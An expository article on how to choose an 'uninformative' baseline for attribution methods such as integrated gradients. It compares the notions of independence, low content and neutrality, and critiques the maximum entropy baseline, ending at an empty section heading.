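# Uninformative baselines in attribution methods and their definition by information theory

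## What is a baseline, and why should it be uninformative?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine learning model by giving each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score for how much it contributed to that output. Many of these methods also run the model on a second, reference input, called the baseline, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the features. The baseline should show what the model does when it has no information to use, so most authors want it to be uninformative. They do not all mean the same thing by "uninformative", and different meanings lead to different baselines and different explanations.

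In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made such a comparison directly. They trained an image classifier on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, then slid a grey square across a test photograph and recorded the classifier's probabilities at each position. One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Researchers call this technique occlusion, and its baseline here is the colour grey. The drop in probability measures the effect of replacing the dog's face with a grey patch. It measures the contribution of the face alone only if the grey patch itself has no effect on the classifier.

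In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline. They treat a network as a function F that turns n numbers into a score between 0 and 1. An attribution for an input x, relative to a baseline x', is a list of n contributions, one for each feature. They include a baseline because people who blame an event on a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. An image network needs a number for every pixel, so an actual image has to represent the absence of the cause.

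### Integrated gradients and completeness

The gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input, fails as an attribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the feature's attribution is 0 even though it is the network's only input.

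Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of F with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. In the one-feature network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole change in the output.

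The attributions add up to the change in output for larger models too, a property that goes by the name of completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give a short proof in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. A small step along the line changes F by the sum, over all features, of the slope times the distance moved, and adding up these changes along the whole line gives the total change in F. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough, and advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x') to check whether they have used enough.

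Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot be used to choose one. It requires the scores to sum to F(x) − F(x'), so changing the baseline x' changes both the total and what the scores mean.

### The reference in other methods

IG is a path method, meaning that it integrates the gradient along a path from x' to x, which in general may be straight or curved. Much of the theory concerns the choice of path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's claim that only IG satisfies its axioms, and they give new proofs of uniqueness from different sets of axioms. In all of this work, the user supplies the baseline along with the model, and the axioms don't specify which one to use.

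The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the average amount by which its arrival raises the total. If N is the set of n players and v(S) is what a group S earns by itself, player i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

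To use this on a model, one has to decide what the model outputs when only the features in S are present. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers have decided this in several ways, which give very different attributions. In one version, called Baseline Shapley, the features in S keep their values from x and the others take theirs from x'. Other versions average the output over values from the data.

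An attribution can depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the output of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG and Baseline Shapley both give each feature 1/2, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. From the baseline (1, 0), both give 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second feature has changed. The model and input are the same in both cases, and the two methods agree, so the change in the explanation comes entirely from the baseline.

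Some attribution methods use a reference implicitly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They note that the common practice of multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. To choose a reference deliberately, they suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" This is sensible advice, but it leaves the choice to the user.

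### A detector of dark pixels

The smallest possible image classifier has a single pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If its score is F(x) = 1 − x, the model detects darkness. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0, only because the pixel is black. The slope of F is −1 everywhere, so the pixel's attribution at x = 0 is (0 − x') × (−1) = x', where x' is the baseline.

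| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Change in score from baseline to input | Attribution of the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (x' = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey (x' = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (x' = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a black baseline, the pixel that determines the output gets zero attribution. The slope is the same in all three rows, so the attributions differ because of the factor (x_i − x'_i). Any feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of 0, however strongly the output depends on it.

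The effect also occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied IG to Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier with over 80% accuracy, and the attributions for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) had described the same problem in methods that multiply gradients by pixel values. If 0 encodes black, these methods never highlight a black ball on a white background.

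### The original requirement

In defining attribution, Sundararajan and colleagues write that most deep networks have a natural baseline at which "the prediction is neutral", such as the black image for object recognition. In their practical advice, they recommend checking that the baseline has "a near-zero score" and add that it should "convey a complete absence of signal".

They give a reason for each part of this advice. If F(x') is close to 0, completeness makes the attributions add up to roughly F(x), so a reader can interpret them as shares of the output without considering the baseline. A low score is not enough, however, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. The picture still shows a microscope, and attributions that use it as the baseline may contain traces of it that have nothing to do with the input.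 The baseline should therefore also contain no signal. They acknowledge that both a black image and an image of pure noise meet this requirement, and they prefer black partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges.

Anyone can compute a baseline's score, but the paper offers no way to measure the absence of signal. It defends the black image as what people would intuitively consider to be no signal. That intuition fails for the dark-pixel detector, because black is the strongest possible signal for it. The score check does catch the mistake in this case, because black scores 1 and white scores 0.

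The score check is not enough to choose a baseline, even for an input with two pixels. Let F(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)x₂, which detects a dark spot (x₁) on a bright background (x₂), and consider the input (0, 1), where F = 1. An all-black baseline and an all-white baseline both score 0, so both pass the check. However, IG gives all the credit to the bright background with the black baseline and to the dark spot with the white one.

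The word "uninformative" came from related work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to describe DeepLIFT's reference values, which they described as typical background values for a feature. Later authors applied it to IG, sometimes as if everyone agreed on its meaning. The list of uninformative baselines in *Best of both worlds* (2021) contains a zero image, a one image, noise, the pixel-wise average and median of the data, and an input that maximises the entropy of the network's output. These images are very different, and IG will generally give different attributions from each.

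### Missingness

Sturmfels and colleagues framed the question as one about missingness, the absence of a feature. Missingness is clearly defined in a cooperative game, because a player is either in a coalition or out of it and the game has a value in both cases. Most machine learning models have no equivalent, because any value a feature can take may carry information for the model, including the value chosen to represent absence.

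For example, a medical model that takes blood sugar as a feature may have correctly learned that very low levels are dangerous. A baseline of all zeros sets blood sugar to 0, which the model treats as an emergency rather than a missing measurement. If a patient's blood sugar really were 0, the level would be fatal, but integrated gradients (IG) would give the feature an attribution of 0 because its value equals the baseline.

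IG gives no credit to a feature that has its baseline value. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this follows from the purpose of a baseline. The baseline value marks a feature as missing, and a missing feature should not get credit. But a baseline value causes problems if it can also be a real observation, such as a black pixel or low blood sugar.

They then try several alternatives for images, each with a drawback. The maximum distance baseline sets every pixel to the permitted value farthest from its value in the input, so no pixel can match, but the baseline then contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy of the image looks like missing information to a person, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring hardly changes the others. A baseline of random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging the attributions over many random baselines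 deals with these matches, but the user has to choose a distribution of baselines.

Sturmfels and colleagues also compared these options with deletion tests, which replace the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones. A deletion test has to fill in the pixels it removes, so it can favour baselines that represent missing pixels in the same way. Sturmfels and colleagues reached no conclusion about which baseline is best. Six years later, *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a new variant of IG, still lists the dependence of explanations on the baseline as a practical difficulty.

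### Softmax, entropy, divergence and mutual information

In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) criticizes the lack of a quantitative measure of missingness and takes one from information theory. This work and most later attempts to measure missingness use a few standard quantities.

A classifier with K classes first computes one number per class, its logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

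$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, logits of (0, 0) give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), and logits of (1.1, 0) give about (0.75, 0.25). Equal logits always give each of K classes a probability of 1/K. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet that is 0.001, so a prediction that favours no class also has a near-zero score for every class. For two classes it is 0.5, so an output that is neutral in the sense of favouring no class is not neutral in the sense of having near-zero scores.

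Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. With logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The distribution (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 1 bit, (0.75, 0.25) has 0.81 bits, and (1, 0), which makes the outcome certain, has 0 bits. The maximum entropy for K classes is log₂ K, which only the uniform distribution reaches. Tan's maximum entropy baseline is the input whose softmax probabilities have the highest entropy.

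The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p lies from another distribution q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence of p from q is 0 only when the two are equal. The divergence of (0.75, 0.25) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.19 bits, but in the opposite direction it is 0.21 bits, so the order matters. When q is uniform, the divergence equals log₂ K − H(p), which is 1 − 0.81 in this example, so raising the entropy of an output is the same as bringing it closer to uniform. q can also be another distribution, such as the class prior, which gives the probabilities of the classes before the model has any input. If three quarters of all cases belong to the first class, an output of (0.75, 0.25) has a divergence of 0 from the prior, while the maximum entropy output of (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.21 bits.

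Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information of X and Y is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is 0 exactly when they are independent. Suppose a pixel X is equally likely to be dark or bright, and let Y be the same pixel in the maximum distance baseline, white for a dark pixel and black for a bright one. Anyone who knows Y also knows whether X is dark or bright, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If random errors flipped Y in a quarter of cases, the mutual information would fall to 0.19 bits.

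Entropy and KL divergence apply to a model's output for a single input, so they can rank fixed baselines. Mutual information cannot rank them, because any baseline that stays the same for every input has zero mutual information with the input. By this measure, a fixed photograph of a dog is as uninformative as a black image, even though a good classifier would confidently label the photograph "dog".

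## Uninformative about what, and to whom?

Authors who ask for an uninformative baseline may want it to be independent of the input they are explaining (independence), to have little content of its own (low content), or to give the model no evidence about the label (neutrality). A baseline can have one of these properties without the others.

The appendix of *Best of both worlds* calls the characteristic "fuzzy", and its six definitions mix all three properties. The black image and the white image are empty. The noise image is full of detail but unrelated to the input. The pixel-wise average and median summarise the dataset. Only the entropy-maximising baseline refers to the model's output, and the paper's version starts from the input, so it is neutral but not independent. For a two-class model, it is the point on the decision boundary nearest to the input's activations in the last layer.

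### Humans, data and models

Tan instead sorts baselines into three groups, those "uninformative for humans, data and models". Most common choices, such as black and random images, are uninformative for humans, although a black image is strong evidence to a model such as the detector of dark pixels. The average of the training images is uninformative for the data. Tan found hardly any earlier baselines designed to be uninformative for the model, and intended the maximum entropy baseline to fill this gap.

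Tan's baseline for the model corresponds to neutrality, and human intuition is mostly about content, because people see no object in a black image or in static. It is less clear what counts as uninformative relative to the data. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a black image is usually a statistical outlier to a pretrained model, as is uniform noise. Information theory defines the surprisal of an outcome as −log₂ of its probability, so a black image can be highly informative relative to the data if such images almost never occur, even though it is a single colour.

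The data also cannot show whether a black image is evidence for a label. Estimating the class probabilities given a black image would require labelled black images, and most datasets have none. The model's output for such an image is therefore an extrapolation.

Tan does not include independence from the input when he describes his three audiences, though he requires it elsewhere. He objects that several baselines retain information from the input to produce better-looking pictures, which he considers a violation of the definition of a baseline.

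### Independence from the input

Independence from the input, which mutual information measures, is not enough to make a baseline uninformative, because a fixed photograph of a dog also satisfies it. Suppose a classifier gives that photograph a score of 0.97 for "dog", and we use it as the baseline for a picture of another dog, which scores 0.98. By completeness, the attributions must sum to 0.01, so there is almost nothing to explain even though the classifier is almost certain.

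A noise baseline is independent of the input only if its distribution does not depend on the input. The Gaussian baseline in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds noise to the input and keeps the result within the valid pixel range. With little noise, the baseline is nearly a copy of the input. As the noise grows, the baseline approaches uniform noise and its mutual information with the input falls towards zero.

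The maximum distance baseline always depends on the input. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the value farthest from a pixel is 0 if the pixel is 128 or brighter, and 255 otherwise. The baseline is therefore a two-tone negative of the photograph. It shows only whether each pixel is 128 or brighter, which is at most 1 bit out of 8, but that is enough to reveal outlines where light areas meet dark ones.

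A blurred baseline loses more information. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that as the blur gets stronger, every location in an image converges to the image's mean value. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits uncompressed, while its mean colour takes up 24. Those 24 bits still come from the input, and a classifier may well use them to tell a forest, which blurs to green, from a seascape, which blurs to blue.

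Tan compared baselines with a deletion test, which measures how much more uncertain the model becomes without the highest-ranked pixels, so a higher score is better. On a simple network for handwritten digits, IG scored 0.131 on average with the maximum distance baseline and 0.274 with the average of the training data. Tan concludes that the more of the current input a baseline contains, the less credible the explanation.

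His own figures for other baselines do not fit this conclusion well. The blurred baseline depends on the input too, and it also scored 0.274. An image filled with the input's mean value, which is what complete blurring produces, scored 0.273, and an image of zeros scored 0.272. On a larger network for small colour photographs, maximum distance and blur both scored 0.379 and the training average scored 0.382, while random attributions scored 0.322. Dependence on the input does not by itself lower the score. The maximum distance baseline may do badly on the digits for another reason, such as pushing every pixel to an extreme value.

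Some authors deliberately make the baseline depend on the input. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) shows IG for a photograph of a baboon, with a greyscale copy as the baseline. The attributions concentrate on the animal's pink face and bottom. The copy differs from the original only in colour, so the attributions can only reflect the effect of colour on the model's output.

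*Best of both worlds* uses the same idea for concepts such as stripes. The method finds a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the concept, and subtracts some amount of that direction from the input's activations. The paper calls this an "informative" baseline because everything except the concept stays in place. The user chooses how much to subtract. Subtracting a small amount makes all the scores small, and subtracting a very large amount makes every direction seem relevant.

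### Content of its own

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the IG baseline as an image without "any information" and gives noise and a completely black image as examples. These are opposite extremes by the most direct measure of an image's content.

The measure is the entropy of the image's histogram, where p_i in the entropy formula is the share of pixels at brightness level i. All the pixels of a black image are at one level, so its entropy is 0 bits per pixel. Uniform noise uses all 256 levels equally often, so its entropy is log₂ 256 = 8 bits per pixel, the maximum. A photograph usually lies in between.

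Entropy in this sense is roughly the number of bits needed to store the image. Static needs many bits because no pixel helps to predict another, but those bits describe only the static. A person who calls both images uninformative means that neither shows an object. Histogram entropy cannot express this because it does not depend on where the pixels are. For example, shuffling the pixels of a dog photograph makes the dog unrecognizable but does not change the histogram entropy.

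Entropy has the same limit when applied to attributions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how concentrated attribution maps are, and notes that measures based only on the distribution of values give no information about location. One method in its comparison had the second-lowest entropy on every network but was the worst at locating objects.

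Counting pairs of neighbouring pixels captures some of the spatial arrangement that a histogram ignores. On a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, half the pixels are black, so the histogram entropy is 1 bit per pixel. A horizontal pair can only be black-white or white-black, which gives 1 bit per pair, or half a bit per pixel. In random black and white noise, all four pairs are equally likely, and the entropy stays at 1 bit per pixel. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) lists second-order entropy of this kind and compressed file size as two ways to approximate the information in an image. The paper tracks image information separately from the entropy of the model's prediction.

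The use of compressed file size comes from *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019). An image's true entropy is not feasible to measure, so *XRAI* uses the image's file size in WebP, a common compression format, as a proxy. Compression can take advantage of repetition at many scales, which a histogram misses.

Kapishnikov and colleagues use this measure to test attribution methods. The test starts with a completely blurred photograph and sharpens the pixels that an attribution ranks highest. At each stage it divides the compressed size of the picture by that of the original and records the classifier's output. A good attribution should bring back the correct class at a small file size. They prefer this to counting pixels because a few pixels along the edges of a cat can convey more than a larger patch of its fur. They start from a blur because blacking out the other pixels would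 create sharp boundaries that affect the classifier.

The test also compares baselines for IG, including a pair of black and white images. With this pair, every pixel has the same total distance from its baselines, since a pixel of brightness x is x from black and 1 − x from white. The scores below are areas under the curve of the model's output against file size, and higher is better.

| Baseline for IG | ResNet50 | Inception |
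|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Four random images | 0.623 | 0.595 |
| Random attributions, for comparison | 0.445 | 0.278 |

Four noise images, with the highest possible content, did better than one black image with none. Averaging over several baselines may account for much of the difference, because using a black and a white image together also did better than using black alone. Either way, the results don't support the idea that less content makes a better baseline.

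Kapishnikov and colleagues do not use file size to choose a baseline. If they did, they would favour constant images but have no basis for choosing among them, because black, white and grey images all compress to almost nothing. By the same measure, noise would have more content than any photograph.

The content of a replacement also depends on how much of the image it covers. A fully grey image is empty, but grey squares scattered over a photograph add edges to it. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) found in its experiments that filling masked squares with zeros, means or a blur left existing patterns in place, triggered new ones, or both.

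### A path that only removes detail

Xu and colleagues worry about this kind of accidental addition. If a change to the image removes information, the drop in the score measures the importance of what was removed, but if the change adds information, the score may change because the model detects something that was not in the original image. They replace the straight line of IG with a path on which the image gradually comes into focus.

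Let L(α) be the image after a Gaussian blur of scale α, so that L(0) is the original. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients from complete blur to complete sharpness:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L(\alpha))}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{dL_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The second factor is the rate at which pixel i changes as the blur changes. A pixel gets a large score if it changes at a scale where the model is sensitive to it.

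The argument for this path comes from scale-space theory, which studies an image at all levels of blur. Its causality axiom requires that local extrema (pixels brighter or darker than all those around them) never become more extreme as the blur increases. Edges and textures correspond to local extrema, so more blur can only destroy these features. Gaussian blur is the only smoothing operation that satisfies the axiom along with conditions of symmetry and consistency across scales.

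Fading an image into noise creates new extrema, which Xu and colleagues blame for spurious regions in IG's explanation of a starfish image. Fading it to black creates none, though it can strengthen existing dark spots. By this standard, noise adds information and blurring only removes it, which is a more useful distinction than their histogram entropies provide.

Xu and colleagues say that their path method, Blur IG, eliminates the baseline parameter. The user no longer supplies a baseline, but the path still starts at a fully blurred image, which has the mean colour of the input. Blur IG satisfies completeness, so its scores sum to F at the input minus F at that blurred image. In practice, a program has to stop at some finite blur. They advise making it strong enough for the result to be "information-less", but give no measure of when that is.

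The blur path did slightly better in the experiments. For 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong label the classifier gave before reaching the correct one. They measured how far apart the two labels are in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 for blur and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline, and the difference barely passed their significance test.

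Another test checked whether the highest attribution scores fell inside regions marked by people. It used AUC, the chance that a pixel inside the region outranks one outside it. On ImageNet, Blur IG reached 0.738, against 0.709 to 0.729 for IG with black, random or black and white baselines. Blur IG also had the best AUC on 141 retinal photographs, at 0.831, but its F1 score, which balances missed pixels against false alarms, was 0.293, lower than the 0.344 for IG with random baselines.

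The causality axiom constrains the image but not the model's output. For photographs of lemons, the most frequent wrong label on the blur path was "ping-pong ball". Blurring a lemon removes its texture and adds no edges, but the smooth round shape that remains is better evidence for a ping-pong ball than the sharp lemon was. Xu and colleagues also blurred the spectrograms of violin recordings for an audio classifier. As the blur increased, the classifier's predictions moved from violin to synthesizer, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. Silence is one of the classes, so even the fully blurred recording is evidence for a label.

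### Evidence for the model

Neutrality is the easiest of the three properties to check, because it only requires running the model. *Best of both worlds* did this with a network that distinguishes vertical bars from horizontal ones and classifies all its test images correctly. If an uninformative baseline is one with a predicted probability of 50%, several of the usual candidates do not qualify. The table lists these results with the other two properties, for greyscale pixels with 256 levels.

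| Baseline | Information about the input | Entropy of its histogram | Probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0 bits | 62% |
| White | None | 0 bits | 100% |
| Noise | None | 8 bits if uniform | 60% on average |
| Dataset average | None about a new input | Depends on the dataset | 66% |
| Blurred input | Some, at least the mean | 0 bits when fully blurred | Not tested |
| Maximum distance | Up to 1 bit per pixel | At most 1 bit | Not tested |

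Black and white have the same values in the first two columns, but the network classifies a white image as vertical with certainty. The 60% average for noise, which was Gaussian in this experiment, is misleading because the network classified some noise images as vertical and others as horizontal with near certainty, giving a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. A set of baselines can be close to neutral on average when hardly any of them is neutral individually. The paper's text describes the dataset average as a tie, but its table gives 66%.

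An input of zeros is neutral in a network that has no bias terms and whose nonlinear functions all pass through the origin, because every layer then outputs zeros. The logits are all 0, so the output favours no class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adds that the output is often near zero in networks with biases too, and calls the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary".

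A zero baseline is arbitrary partly because the meaning of zero depends on how the programmer encoded the pixels. Tan scaled the brightness of his digits to run from −0.42 to 2.82, so an image of all zeros is dark grey and a black image has the value −0.42 at every pixel.

### What each property guarantees

Total attributions can be compared across inputs when the baseline is independent of the input. If two inputs share a baseline, the difference between their total attributions equals the difference between their outputs, because F(x') is the same for both. If each input has its own blurred baseline, the totals can differ even when the outputs are equal. With a fixed baseline, however, pixels that match it receive no attribution. The maximum distance baseline avoids this problem, but it has to depend on the input because no single image differs from every possible input at every pixel.

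If low content means a constant image, the baseline has no shapes that could show up in the attributions. This requirement excludes the altered photograph of a microscope that scores zero for "elephant". The attributions may still fail to account for the prediction, however. With a white baseline, the bar network's attributions for a correctly classified vertical bar sum to about 0, because the network is just as certain about the blank white image.

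A neutral baseline makes the sum of the attributions meaningful. If the baseline scores 50% and the bar scores 100%, the attributions sum to 0.5, which is how far the input moves the model's output from neutral. However, neutrality only constrains the output. An image with strong signs of a vertical bar and equally strong signs of a horizontal one could also score 50%. With that image as the baseline, IG would credit some of the input's pixels for removing the horizontal signs.

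## How does the maximum entropy baseline work, and how well has it done?

A black or white image is neutral only by luck, so Tan searches for a neutral input instead. His maximum entropy baseline, which Tan presented at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2023 after a preprint in 2022, is the input at which the model's class probabilities have the highest entropy:

$$B = \arg\max_x H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\bigr)$$

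Here f(x) is the list of logits. If we treat the dark-pixel detector's score, 1 − x, as the probability of "dark", then x is the probability of "bright". The entropy peaks at 1 bit when x = 0.5, so the baseline is mid-grey. A black pixel then gets an attribution of 0.5 for "dark", as before, and a white pixel gets −0.5.

### Finding the baseline

A real network has far too many possible inputs to check, so a program looks for the maximum by gradient ascent. It computes the slope of the entropy with respect to each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the uphill direction, and repeats. With natural logarithms, the slope with respect to the logit of class k is

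$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

and the chain rule converts the slopes for the logits into slopes for the pixels.

A step raises the logit of class k if its surprisal, −ln p_k, is above the average surprisal, H, and lowers the logit if it is below. At probabilities of (0.75, 0.25), the slopes of the entropy with respect to the two logits are −0.21 and +0.21, so a step brings the classes closer together. At (0.5, 0.5) both slopes are 0 and the search stops. At (0.999, 0.001) the slopes are only about 0.007 in size, so a search that starts from a confidently classified image makes slow progress at first. Gradient ascent can also get stuck at a local maximum, so it does not guarantee the highest possible entropy.

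Tan uses two versions of the baseline. One gives every pixel the same value, so the search is over a single number. The other lets each pixel take its own value.

The restriction can prevent the baseline from being neutral. For example, the two-pixel detector gives a dark spot on a bright background the probability (1 − x₁)x₂. If both pixels have the value v, this probability is (1 − v)v, which is at most 0.25, so the entropy is at most about 0.81 bits. Without the restriction, the input (0, 0.5) gives a probability of 0.5 and the full 1 bit, as do other inputs.

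The search depends only on the model, so one run provides a baseline for every input. Tan lists this as an advantage, along with independence from the input. He also argues that the baseline accounts for correlations between features, because the model has learned them from the data. This argument is less convincing, because a classifier learns the correlations that help it predict labels, and nothing in the formula favors inputs that resemble the data.

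### An earlier version that stays near the input

*Best of both worlds* had already proposed an entropy-maximising baseline in 2021. It works on the activations a of a hidden layer instead of on pixels, and it adds a penalty for moving away from the input's own activations. The printed formula is

$$a' = \arg\min_x \; \lVert a - x \rVert + \lambda\, H(h(x))$$

where h is the rest of the network and λ is a large positive number. As printed, the formula does the opposite of what its name promises. Minimising a sum that contains +λH makes the entropy small, so the result would be a set of activations about which the network is very confident. The sign in front of λ should be negative.

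This looks like a misprint rather than a mistake in the experiments. The derivation in the same appendix sets the network's output at the baseline to exactly 0.5. On the bar network, the measured output was 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

With the sign corrected, the solution trades off entropy against distance. Suppose the last layer of a two-class network outputs a logit equal to the distance d from the decision boundary. Moving slightly closer to the boundary reduces the entropy term by λ·d·σ′(d) per unit of distance, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, and increases the distance term by 1. Near the boundary σ′ is about 1/4, so the two balance at d ≈ 4/λ. With λ = 100, the search stops at d ≈ 0.04, where the probability is 0.51, and the output approaches 0.5 only as λ grows.

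The derivation in the appendix skips this compromise and moves the activations straight to the nearest point on the boundary. If w holds the weights of the last layer and b is its bias, the baseline is

$$a' = a - (w^{\top}a + b)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The attribution of a concept, such as stripes, then has a simple formula. For a concept with direction v, of length 1, it is

$$\left(\frac{v^{\top}w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^{2}\bigl(\sigma(w^{\top}a + b) - 0.5\bigr)$$

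The first factor is the squared cosine of the angle between the concept and the weights. The second is how far the output lies from neutral. If the network is certain of the class, a concept in the same direction as the weights gets 0.5, and one at an angle of 60 degrees gets 0.125.

*Best of both worlds* compares this baseline with a black image. Its measure is the average attribution of a concept in a network trained to recognise it, minus the highest average attribution in a network for which the concept is irrelevant, so higher is better. On the bars, each baseline scored higher in three of six comparisons. For orientation in the middle layer, the median was 0.47 with maximum entropy and 0.33 with black, but for colour in the last layer it was 0.34 with maximum entropy and 0.56 with black.

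On photographs of objects pasted onto scenes, the black image did better than the entropy-maximising baseline. In the last layer, its medians for six concepts ranged from 0.15 to 0.21, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 for the entropy-maximising baseline. The paper suggests that the attributions fit the concept directions poorly in layers with many dimensions. This can happen in the two-class formula because the baseline differs from the input only along w, so a concept that points mostly in other directions receives almost no attribution.

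In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) also put the baseline on the decision boundary, but in the input space. Their algorithm samples many points on the boundary and picks one for each input by a fixed criterion. With two classes, every point on the boundary has the maximum entropy, so the criterion alone determines which point is picked. They want the sign of an attribution to show whether raising or lowering a feature pushes the case towards a class, for example whether a larger hippocampus counts as evidence against Alzheimer's disease. They tested the method only on synthetic data.

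### Comparisons with a correct explanation

Attributions for real networks are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer, so Tan first built small tables of data where he did know it. In each table of 10,000 rows, some of the features jointly determined the label and the rest were irrelevant, so a correct explanation gives credit only to the relevant ones. He trained a two-layer network on 80% of the rows, and it classified every row correctly, including those held back for testing.

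He then tried baselines that set every feature to the same value, covering the whole valid range. For each one, he ran IG with 100 steps and used KL divergence to measure how far the attributions were from the correct ones. He also plotted the entropy of the model's output at each baseline. The error was lowest near the value with the highest entropy, and the usual zero, black, white and random baselines all had clearly higher errors.

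Some of those failures have little to do with entropy. The main figure shows attributions for a row in which every feature is 0. A zero baseline is identical to that row, so IG gives every feature an attribution of 0. Tan defines the black and white baselines by the lowest and highest values in the input, so they match the row as well. He got consistent results for the rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the agreement between error and entropy does not depend on this one case. However, if the tables contain only zeros and ones, as these rows suggest, any value in between avoids matching a feature, which may partly explain the high-entropy baseline's success.

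MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has no correct explanations to compare with, so Tan built a combined map for each test image from the maps of 17 attribution methods. He weighted each map by its score on a simple deletion test. For each network, he then took 100 random digits and looked for the single-value baseline whose IG map ranked the pixels most like the combined map.

He began with a fully connected network and a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. In both, the best baselines clustered almost exactly at the entropy maximum. Both maxima were near 0, so he added two networks with maxima elsewhere. In those networks, the best baselines shifted towards the entropy maximum but did not centre on it.

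The vote is a poor substitute for ground truth. It includes IG, both alone and combined with SmoothGrad, so the experiment partly compares IG with itself. It also includes a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, which implies a reference of zeros, so the vote may favour baselines near 0. One of the added networks is the fully connected network with its inputs shifted by a constant, which should move the best baseline and the entropy maximum together. Only the other, a more complex CNN, provides much independent evidence, and the agreement was looser there.

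### The entropy-based deletion test

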